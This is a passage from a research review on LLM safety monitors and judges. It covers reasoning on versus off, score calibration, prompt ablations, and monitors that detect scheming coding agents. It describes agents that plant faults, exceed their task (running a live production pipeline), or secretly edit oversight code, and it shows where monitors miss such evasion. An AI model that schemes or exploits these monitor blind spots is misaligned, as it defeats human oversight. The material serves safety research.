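An operator may prescribe steps to improve the monitor's judgement or to leave a record that a reviewer can check. These results give reason to doubt such a record, because a monitor may skip a prescribed step in its native reasoning and still return a well-formed score. With many commercial models the operator wouldn't find out, because the provider doesn't show the full reasoning. Steps that a reviewer needs to see should therefore go in the visible output, even though the model then reasons twice.

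The evidence is weaker for the first purpose. The rules in *ReasonIF* concern the form of the reasoning, and a model might well be more likely to follow an instruction to list credentials than one to reason in capitals. It might also list them without being told to, in which case the instruction would be harmless but of little use.

### Several policies at once

The test closest to real monitoring comes from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI fine-tuned these two open reasoning models from its gpt-oss models to read a written policy and label content under it. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. Each added policy makes the instructions longer, but OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each case had or how accuracy changed with that number.

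The table gives the share of cases with all policies correct, before and after the further training.

| Size | Original gpt-oss model | Safeguard version |
|---|---|---|
| 120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |

On the same test, gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%.

A score of 46.3% sounds alarming for a safety classifier, but this way of scoring makes even a good classifier look poor. If a model labels each policy correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all n policies right with probability pⁿ. For p = 90%, this gives:

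| Policies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 48% | 35% |

If errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time on each policy would score about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on cases with seven policies. Full independence is unlikely, since a confusing case may be hard under several policies. With five policies, the model's score could range from 50%, if no case had more than one error, to 90%, if all the errors fell on the same cases.

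By the same arithmetic, the gap between models is smaller on each policy. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b leads the model it was trained from by 13.8 points. If errors are independent, the two scores correspond to about 86% and 80% per policy with five policies, or about 93% and 89% with ten. OpenAI also ran two public tests, where the safeguard model led by 2.5 and 2.6 points in F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. F1 is not accuracy and the cases were different, but the lead on several policies may come from little more than a small advantage on each one.

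Work on simpler rules suggests that multiplying the success rates for each rule gives a reasonable first estimate of how often a model obeys them all. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and found that this estimate was roughly right. For much longer lists it is probably too high, because in IFScale the success rate per rule also falls as the list grows.

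Which rules an operator adds can matter more than how many. *When Instructions Multiply* also reports how often GPT-4o obeys single instructions. It always included a title and always avoided commas when told to. It wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time, paragraphs 87% and bullet points 88%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that GPT-4o would obey the first two rules together 100% of the time, but the other three together only 56% of the time.

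OpenAI's test shows that training on the task matters. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model did about as well as gpt-5-thinking and much better than the general model six times its size. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy. All six models in the test reason, so it doesn't compare reasoning with answering directly.

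### Consulting the policy or drifting away from it

Reasoning could help with a long policy because the model can find the relevant lines and check the case against each one. It could also hurt if the model refers to the policy less and less as it reasons and bases its answer on its own argument instead.

For rules that decide the label, the first account has better support. Reasoning helped most where a model had to keep track of many things, as with Opus 4 at 250 words and the planning rules in the Hunyuan models. The best evidence for drift is that results improved when Fu and colleagues repeated the rules after the reasoning, but those rules governed only the form of the answer. The support for the first account is indirect, because none of these experiments gave a monitor a short and a long version of the same policy with reasoning on and off.

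In a monitor, drift may look more like misquoting the policy than forgetting it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given, but doesn't say how often this happens. A monitor that misquotes "people who do not need access" as "people outside the company" would reason correctly to the wrong label, probably with confidence. A policy with many similar rules creates more chances to mix them up. Where the reasoning is visible, an operator can look for misquotes by comparing the rules it cites with the ones in the prompt.

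## Classifiers tested with reasoning on and off

A monitor has to label cases, but few of the experiments so far had a model do this with reasoning both on and off. Two larger studies did, and their main results seem to conflict. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning made detectors much worse at a strict threshold. Apollo Research found that reasoning improved small judges and barely changed the strongest ones.

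### Safety and hallucination detectors

In the Apple study, *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In safety detection, the model labels a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the source supports the whole answer. The researchers took nine sets of safety cases and six sets of hallucination cases from public benchmarks.

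The models fell into three groups. Five instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, reasoned only when prompted to. Three reasoning models reasoned by default, and an empty reasoning block switched this off. Three more models had been fine-tuned for the task: a Llama-3-8B trained on about 128,000 safety cases with written reasoning, and two sizes of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

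The researchers used the probability of the label token as the score in both conditions. With reasoning on, they let the model finish reasoning, appended the start of the label field and read the probability of the label as the next token. Scoring both conditions the same way avoids confusing the effect of reasoning with the effect of a different scoring method.

These are the results for the fine-tuned models, in percent. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of at most 1% and averaged over the benchmarks.

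| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy, on | Accuracy, off | Recall, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (safety) | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Lynx-8B (hallucination) | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Lynx-70B (hallucination) | 86.5 | 76.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy and lowered recall in all three models. The strict limit on false positives matters because the safety classifier, with reasoning on and its default threshold of 0.5, flags 15.3% of harmless cases. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get about 153,000 false alarms a day.

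The gap narrows at looser limits. At 5%, Lynx-8B catches slightly more with reasoning than without it (60.5% against 59.0%), but the safety classifier still catches much less with reasoning (46.0% against 62.6%).

Most of the gap between the safety classifier's results with and without reasoning appeared only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of harmful cases with reasoning and 31.8% without, at the 1% false positive limit. Fine-tuning lowered the first figure to 13.8% and raised the second to 40.0%, so the resulting gap is a poor estimate for a monitor built by prompting alone. The Lynx-70B averages may also be unreliable, because the model's recall on one benchmark, FinanceBench, is identical to Lynx-8B's at every false positive rate, which looks like a copying error.

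### Reasoning models without fine-tuning

The three reasoning models are closer to the models an operator would prompt. Each has about 32 billion parameters, and R1-Distill is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and task | Accuracy, on | Accuracy, off | Recall, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think, safety | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
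| R1-Distill, safety | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| K2-Think, hallucination | 85.7 | 83.1 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| R1-Distill, hallucination | 85.0 | 81.4 | 35.0 | 51.3 |

On hallucination, reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at 1%. On safety, it lowered recall by 18–24 points with hardly any gain in accuracy, and R1-Distill's accuracy fell. Reasoning also made these models slightly worse at ranking safety cases overall. For QwQ-32B, the chance that a random unsafe text scores above a random safe one fell from 87.2% to 85.8%. On hallucination cases, the same measure rose from 88.9% to 92.1%.

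Average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was lower with reasoning in all 19 combinations of model and task across the three groups, while accuracy was higher in 16. Chegini and colleagues say the trade-off persists across all models and datasets, but their tables contain clear exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. It rarely raised a false alarm there, so the 1% limit reduced its recall only slightly.

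Any harm from the unfamiliar empty block would lower the scores with reasoning off, so it can't explain why those scores were better at the strict limit.

### How errors end near certainty

To see where the false alarms came from, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each token, appended the label field and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. Averaged over all the false alarms, it climbed steadily to near certainty in both tasks.

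Part of this climb comes from how they chose the cases. A false alarm is a harmless case that ends above 50%, so the average for false alarms must also end above 50%. The selection doesn't explain why the average ends near 100%, which is the harmful part.

A model reads its own earlier reasoning as it writes, so a tentative remark can become a premise. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new information, and was wrong. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the first short stretch of reasoning largely determines whether a model refuses a request, and that later text tends to preserve the decision. Refusing is a different task from monitoring, but if monitors behave similarly, much of their reasoning makes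 them more confident without adding evidence.

Correct flags also end up with scores near certainty, so they become hard to tell apart from incorrect ones. The hypothetical monitor below scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

| Score | Harmful, off | Harmless, off | Harmful, on | Harmless, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 40 | 1 | 78 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 40 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 75 | 18 | 86 |

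With a threshold of 0.5, reasoning raises accuracy from 77.5% to 84% and cuts false alarms from 25 to 14. A limit of 1% allows only one false alarm. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.95 meets the limit and catches 40 harmful texts. With reasoning, 12 harmless texts sit in the top band among 78 harmful ones. If the monitor orders those 90 texts no better than chance, the expected number of harmful texts above the second-highest harmless one is

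2 × 78 / (12 + 1) = 12

so recall falls to about 12%. If all 90 have exactly the same score, no threshold separates them and recall is zero.

Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning shows the same pattern in real data. Reasoning corrected 705 of its 1,095 false alarms on safety cases and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453. But recall at 1% didn't improve, because it depends on the most confident false alarms, not their number at the default threshold.

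All this fits the earlier hypothesis that reasoning pushes a monitor's confidence towards the extremes.

### Overconfidence from training and from longer reasoning

Reasoning training may make a model overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages confident guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3, while saying "I don't know" gets 0. The reward for a right answer is also the same whether the model was 60% or 99% sure.

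Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this kind of reward. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only the confidence levels where accuracy is lower than confidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They trained and tested the model with native reasoning off, so switching reasoning off doesn't necessarily remove overconfidence that came from training.

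Letting a trained model reason for longer can have a similar effect. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in statements about the climate. Its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that the effect varies by model. It measured calibration error as the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Going from low to high reasoning raised this error by 7 points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude.

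*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found evidence in the other direction, using tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, models with long reasoning became less confident, while models with short reasoning stayed confident even though they missed more of the solutions. Long reasoning can therefore reveal difficulty as well as hide it, and an operator can't assume either without testing the monitor.

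### Two ways to read a score

A program can take a monitor's score from the probabilities of its label tokens or from a number that the model writes. For a yes-or-no label, the first method gives

score = P("Unsafe") / (P("Unsafe") + P("Safe"))

where P is the model's probability for each word at the place where the label goes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that keeping only the chosen label instead creates many ties and discards most of the information about ranking.

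The same idea works for a severity scale. Suppose a monitor assigns 55% probability to a score of 7 and 45% to 8 for one transcript, and 55% to 7 and 45% to 6 for another. It would most likely write 7 for both. The weighted averages are 7.45 and 6.55, so the first transcript ranks higher, and a threshold of 7 on the average flags only the first.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and found that the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the prompt asked for a brief explanation first, GPT-4o's probabilities concentrated around one score, and their typical spread shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so the average added little information to the score the model wrote. Removing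 the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the average but only 1.4 for the most likely score.

Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. In one prompt, they asked the model for a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then read both the label's probability and the stated confidence. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
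|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning worsened the first kind of score and improved the second. With reasoning on, the two methods performed almost equally well on average, although stated confidence detected nothing on four of the nine benchmarks.

Tied scores can cause such failures. Suppose a monitor gives a confidence of 95 to 60 of 100 harmful texts and 4 of 100 harmless ones, and never gives a higher score. A threshold of 95 produces a false positive rate of 4%, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero. Scoring by token probabilities might spread those 64 texts between 0.93 and 0.999. If 35 harmful texts then score above the second-highest harmless one, recall is 35%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster on a few values shared by right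 and wrong answers, even after training meant to calibrate them.

The prompt in the Apple study may have put stated scores at a disadvantage. It defined confidence as certainty that the label is correct, but one of its two sample outputs paired "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. A model that followed the definition would not give such low confidence to the label it chose.

### Averaging the modes and changing the prompt

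To fix this, the researchers averaged the token scores from the two modes. A false alarm that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without it averages 0.645, while a harmful text that scores 0.99 and 0.85 averages 0.92. The score without reasoning can therefore separate cases that both scored near the maximum with reasoning. The second run adds few output tokens because the model writes only a label.

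On CovidQA, averaging the scores from reasoning on and reasoning off raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Averaging helped the five instruction-tuned models less on safety detection. It beat reasoning off in three of them, by at most 1.3 points, while for Qwen2.5-32B its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for reasoning off. An operator who cares only about safety detection at a strict false positive limit would lose little by leaving reasoning off.

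Another fix was to instruct the model in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised recall at 1% on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. With reasoning off, the gains were smaller or absent, but the models still did better overall than with reasoning on.

Few experiments try different prompts on a classifier in both modes, and in this one the prompt mattered more with reasoning on. Asking for a confidence had a similar effect. Compared with the main prompt, it raised QwQ-32B's average recall from 8.1% to 16.8% with reasoning and lowered it from 31.7% to 30.6% without. Both edits ask the model to think about its certainty, so they change more than the wording. The results fit the hypothesis that edits which change how a model approaches a decision affect it at least as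 much with reasoning as without.

### Sixteen judges of coding agents

Apollo Research tested 16 commercial models as judges on 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Each was a real session in which a language model had planted a fault, such as an exposed credential, an ignored instruction, exposed personal data, an unauthorised deletion or a security hole. Each judge read the whole transcript and a rubric for that kind of fault, then gave a score from 1 to 10, once with native reasoning off and once with it on a high setting.

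Reasoning helped the small judges most. Without it, their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning raised these correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both reached 0.89 without reasoning. With it, Opus 4.8's correlation rose by only 0.012, and its scores were on average 0.12 points closer to the reference. GPT-5.5's scores were 0.05 points closer with reasoning, but its rank correlation didn't improve, and each transcript cost an extra 10 cents.

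*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds some support for the result on small models. Reasoning made Qwen3 4B less susceptible to every judging bias the paper tested, including bias from the order of the answers and from irrelevant details.

The reference scores come from language models, so reasoning could improve a judge's measured results partly by making the judge more like those models. The models had information about which fault was in each transcript, so any mistakes the judge shares with them are more likely to be about the fault's severity.

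### Severity bias and shared errors

The judges' scores differed more from one another than most judges' own scores did between reasoning on and off. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data and cost money. The reference score was 8. Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 on the grounds that the harm was trivial, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Of these judges, only the two GPT models would have flagged it at a threshold of 7.

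Claude models generally scored low and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored high. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often scored above the other judges but on average scored at or below the reference. This kind of bias can vary along the scale, with mild cases scored too high and severe ones too low, so adding a constant to every score may not correct it.

Related models made similar errors on the same transcripts. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than any judge agreed with the reference (0.90 at best). Agreement between two judges with correlated errors is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

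It also limits what averaging can achieve. If two judges have errors of the same typical size s and the correlation between the errors is r, then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + r) / 2)

Averaging reduces the typical error by about 6% with r = 0.78 and by about 19% with r = 0.3, an invented figure for two unrelated judges. Running one judge twice reduces its random variation but not its bias, and Apollo Research found that this barely helped the strongest models.

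The best combinations of two or three judges all used models from different providers. Opus 4.8 alone reached a rank correlation of 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. These small gains are probably overstated because Apollo Research chose and tested the combinations on the same transcripts. Averaging two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive model, which may matter more to an operator with a limited budget.

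### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. The Apple study found that accuracy rose and recall at 1% fell in the same runs. Apollo Research reported only how well the scores matched the reference and ranked the transcripts. Recall at 1% depends on a handful of high-scoring harmless cases, and a change in their order would hardly affect a correlation across 2,904 transcripts. Apollo's frontier judges could therefore have lost recall at a strict limit without any visible change in the results.

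The scoring methods also differ. Apollo's judges stated their scores. In the Apple study, reasoning helped stated scores even at the 1% limit, so the two studies' results agree on this point.

"Off" means different things in the two studies. With reasoning off, the Apple detectors wrote only a label. Apollo's prompt required a detailed rationale before the score, so its judges still reasoned even with native reasoning off. Apollo Research suggests this may be why the frontier models gained so little from native reasoning.

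The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, a hallucination benchmark whose questions require working through a paragraph, but changed it by no more than 4 points on any of the nine safety benchmarks. Whether a short prompt is unsafe may be obvious, or may depend on a convention that the model can't work out by reasoning. Judging a long transcript in which the monitor has to follow a credential from one file to another is probably more like DROP.

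Model size explains the gains better than the losses. Apollo's small judges had more room to improve than the frontier ones. But in the Apple study, recall at 1% fell in models of every size from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't clearly prevent that loss. However, none of those models was as capable as Apollo's best judges.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports giving monitors more time to reason. When several monitors watched the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, those that were reasoning models predicted its behaviour better at higher reasoning effort. In a test with another agent, o4-mini, prediction improved faster with extra effort when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI did not compare reasoning with direct answers, and it measured overall prediction rather than performance at a strict false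 positive rate. In another experiment, Qwen3 monitors did better with thinking than with one-token answers.

Operators who rank transcripts for review, or who use a small judge model, therefore have good reason to leave reasoning on. Operators who block traffic automatically and can tolerate very few false alarms should also test the judge with reasoning off.

### What remains after reasoning is switched off

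Switching reasoning off doesn't restore the model as it was before reasoning training. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on direct solutions to mathematics problems and another on the same total number of solutions, but with a mixture of direct solutions and long reasoning. With reasoning off, the second version solved 77.4% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 53.1% for the first. Its answers were about seven times as long and contained 64,622 instances of words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the first version's contained none.

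A monitor that writes only a label still has the weights of a model trained to reason. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied the internal activity of three models that can run with reasoning on or off. Further training with reasoning off made activity in that mode more like activity with reasoning on. Reversing this shift removed 42–79% of the accuracy that nine of the trained models had gained. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the boundary between the modes is not fixed. An update to a model can therefore change what its "off" setting does.

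The Apple figures allow a rough comparison with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. With reasoning off, it caught 36.1% of unsafe cases at the 1% limit, and the three reasoning models of similar size caught 31.7–39.9%. With reasoning on, it caught 24.1% and the others caught 8.1–22.3%. Reasoning training may thus have left direct classification intact but worsened the overconfidence after written reasoning. This is only weak evidence about the effect of the training, because the four models also differ in other training, and the instruction-tuned model used prompted reasoning while the others used native reasoning.

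## Experiments on monitoring prompts and on training monitors

Most of the classifier experiments kept the prompt fixed and changed the reasoning setting. In the study that published the credentials prompt, Apollo Research instead removed or shortened parts of the prompt and measured how the monitor's scores changed.

The study used five prompts, one each for exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, security problems and unauthorised deletions. Each prompt is about 281 lines long and has the same 15 sections. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,094 transcripts, using the prompt that matched each transcript's problem. Native reasoning was off, so the models reasoned only in the analysis they were prompted to write. With the full prompt, their scores differed from the reference scores by 0.975 points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.83.

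### Cutting one part at a time

The table shows the effect of removing each part, averaged across the three models and five problems. Apollo Research estimated from resampled transcripts that changes below about 0.04 in calibration error or 0.05 in rank correlation could be noise.

| Part removed | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
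| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Instruction to judge only the agent's actions | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Lists of mitigating and aggravating factors | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Definition of the problem | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Questions about context, with the factor lists | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| Lists of violations, acceptable practices and edge cases | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Prompting the model to write out its reasoning mattered most. In this test, the prompt told the model not to write out its analysis but kept the rubric, the example, and the steps, which it listed as things to consider. Deleting the steps as well raised the loss to 0.342, so about three quarters of that loss came from not writing out the analysis. The loss was large for personal data (0.41) and credentials (0.37) but only 0.05 for ignored instructions.

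Removing the rubric or the example from the prompt changed the level of the scores but not their ranking. The rubric and the example therefore matter to an operator who uses a fixed threshold, but not to one who only needs a ranking. The effect of removing the example was barely larger than the noise.

The last row is surprising: replacing those lists with an instruction to use judgement did no measurable harm, even though they contain much of the operator's policy. This is probably because the rubric repeats much of their content. In the credentials prompt, for instance, both the list of acceptable practices and the first row of the rubric mention environment variables and placeholder keys.

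The rubric's effect is partly built into the study. The models that produced the reference scores worked from a similar rubric, so a monitor without the rubric should match those scores less closely. The 0.084 effect therefore shows that the rubric moves a monitor towards the operator's convention, as intended, but not that the resulting scores measure harm better.

### Native reasoning in place of prescribed steps

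Apollo Research also tested two prompts at three settings of native reasoning. One was the full prompt. The other, about 67 lines long, left out all the procedural steps and rules but kept the definition, the rubric and a worked example without reasoning. The table gives their calibration errors.

| Native reasoning | Full prompt | Without the procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.975 | 1.305 | 0.330 |
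| Medium | 0.982 | 1.091 | 0.109 |
| High | 0.994 | 1.056 | 0.062 |

Native reasoning did not lower the error with the full prompt, but it lowered the error with the short prompt by 0.25 points, about three quarters of the increase caused by shortening the prompt. So the two kinds of reasoning largely substitute for each other, which would explain why the strongest of the 16 judges Apollo Research compared gained so little from native reasoning.

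The result also supports the earlier prediction that deleting the reasoning steps would barely change the scores of a model that reasons natively. Apollo Research didn't test the matching prediction about the rubric, because it removed the rubric only when native reasoning was off.

Some of the remaining 0.062 may be unrelated to reasoning. The procedure includes the lists of violations and acceptable practices, and native reasoning can't recover a policy the model was never given.

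On one problem, ignored instructions, the better prompt depended on the reasoning setting, which the averages don't show. The short prompt was worse than the full one by 0.14 with native reasoning off but better by 0.20 with it on high. Most of the change came from the short prompt improving, but the full prompt also got 0.08 worse. The noise for a single problem is probably about twice the noise for all five, or 0.09, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. An operator who uses a reasoning model to monitor for ignored instructions might do better with the short prompt, which is a quarter the length of the full one.

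The short prompt's disadvantage also varied by model. At the high setting, it was 0.02 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.06 for GPT-5.4 and 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The example in a shorter prompt

Removing several parts of the prompt together gave different results from removing them one at a time. Apollo Research made a lean prompt that kept prompted reasoning, the rubric and the example but dropped the definition, the context questions, the lists of rules and the instruction to judge only the agent's actions. Apollo then removed the rubric, the example or both from the lean prompt. The figures are increases in calibration error relative to the full prompt.

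| Prompt | With example | Without example | Effect of losing the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Lean, with rubric | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.132 |
| Lean, without rubric | 0.161 | 0.471 | 0.310 |

The example helped about three times as much in the lean prompt as in the full one, and about seven times as much when the rubric was also removed. The barest prompt tells the model to list and analyse every incident and then choose a number from 1 to 10, without explaining what the numbers mean. The solved example is then the only reference for what a score means. Even the barest prompt lowered rank correlation by only 0.021, so the monitor still ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order.

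The effect of removing the example varies by problem. With the rubric in place, the increase in error stayed about the same for credentials (0.113 with the example and 0.101 without), but for personal data it rose from 0.126 to 0.445.

Other parts could also stand in for each other. The lean prompt was 0.059 worse than the full one, but restoring either the context questions or the instruction to judge only the agent's actions reduced the gap to about 0.015. Removing one part from a complete prompt can therefore make that part look useless when another part makes up for its absence. Two studies could easily reach different conclusions about the value of examples just because one used a longer rubric.

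All of these cuts were tested with native reasoning off, so they don't show whether reasoning changes the value of an example. The nearest evidence is that removing the example lowered performance by a further 0.029 for models told not to write an analysis, compared with 0.045 for models that did write one. But the difference is well within the noise, and the reasoning had already been removed from the first group's example. Answering the question would require running the full and lean prompts, with and without the example, with native reasoning both on and off.

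### Shortening the text instead of deleting it

An operator who wants a shorter prompt can also keep every part and use fewer words. This worked much better than deletion:

| Prompt | Lines | Increase in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, with a short example | 127 | 0.044 |
| Reasoning and example only | 147 | 0.161 |
| Reasoning and rubric only | 114 | 0.191 |
| All sections in brief, no example | 74 | 0.064 |
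| Definition, request to reason and rubric, in brief | 34 | 0.173 |
| Reasoning procedure only, in full | 95 | 0.471 |

The 34-line prompt did much better than the 95-line one, which has a detailed procedure but no scale. It was also the only rewrite that lowered rank correlation by more than the noise, though only slightly more (0.053).

Neither the 74-line prompt nor the 114-line prompt has an example, but the shorter one lost only 0.064 while the longer one lost 0.191. The shorter prompt's brief lists of violations and acceptable practices probably made up for much of the missing example. However, the 0.064 is an average that includes a loss of 0.36 on credentials and a gain of 0.15 on ignored instructions. An operator who shortened the credentials prompt because of the average would get a much worse monitor.

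These results give little evidence that a long policy harms a monitor, at least with native reasoning off, but cutting most of the policy's words lowers performance only slightly on average.

### Searching for a better prompt

Researchers can also test how much the wording matters by writing many prompts and comparing them. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* for monitors that look for scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to do its task. Each monitor received the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and wrote an analysis before giving a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

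Real cases of scheming are scarce, so the researchers chose their prompts using 2,000 synthetic transcripts. Half came from STRIDE, in which one model writes a whole transcript and revises it until another model rates it as realistic. The other half came from Gloom, in which one model plays the agent and another simulates its tools. The test set contained 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software sandboxes, some with a harmful side task. A program checked whether the agent had completed the side task, so these labels, unlike Apollo Research's, don't depend on a model's judgment.

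The measure is average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1.

In the simplest method, a sweep, the team tried 15 prompts (12 written by language models and 3 by hand) with each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and kept the best combination of prompt and model. The combination chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on the test set, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866.

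They then tried to improve the winners by hand, in up to three rounds:

1. Group the transcripts that the monitor got wrong by the type of mistake.
2. Find other prompts that led to the right answer on those transcripts, and identify the instruction responsible.
3. Write five versions of the prompt that add this instruction, from a gentle hint to a strict rule.
4. Keep the version that scores best on separate synthetic transcripts.

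They also used two programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Neither approach generally beat the sweep, and some of the new prompts did worse on the test set. The only significant gain came from refining prompts by hand on STRIDE.

Storf and colleagues compare the process to whack-a-mole. An instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" makes the monitor more suspicious of every transcript, which corrects one type of mistake but causes others. One automatically written prompt also contained long passages on content moderation and recruitment, which probably reflect its synthetic training cases more than anything in the test.

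Their conclusion that performance levels off after a sweep is a little too strong. A short prompt that they refined by hand from a single sentence had the highest test score, 0.895, which was about 0.03–0.04 higher than that of the prompt that the sweep chose on the same data. This score is the best of many, so it may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the starting point for refinement matters.

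Poor synthetic data doesn't seem to explain the plateau, because a prompt that the team chose and refined on 1,000 transcripts from the sandboxes themselves scored only 0.81.

The form of the answer mattered far more than the wording. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it answered yes or no, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.91 on the ten-point scale. The 0.27 doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 40% of harmless ones. To reach a 20% false positive rate, the operator can only ignore half the alarms at random, which leaves a recall of 45%. Average recall across false positive rates from 0 to 20% is then 0.225. A score from 1 to 10 lets the operator keep the most suspicious cases instead.

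### A reasoning model still needed a good prompt

Storf and colleagues repeated the comparison on Kimi K2.6, an open model with native reasoning. The best of the 15 prompts raised its score by 0.19 over an unoptimised baseline. Refinement by hand, an automatic optimiser and fine-tuning on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts all produced scores within noise of that result.

The improvement was very uneven across the five test environments:

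| Environment | Baseline | Best prompt from the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 |
| Office and banking tools | 0.731 | 0.990 |
| Longer office tasks | 0.479 | 0.784 |
| Code that controls the model's own oversight | 0.433 | 0.749 |

A monitor can recognize downloading and running a malicious script as wrong under almost any prompt, but it may see nothing wrong with a change to logging code unless the prompt includes an instruction to look for attempts to evade oversight. This fits the view that monitors that reason don't need general advice but can't work out a criterion missing from the prompt, although the study doesn't compare the prompts with reasoning on and off.

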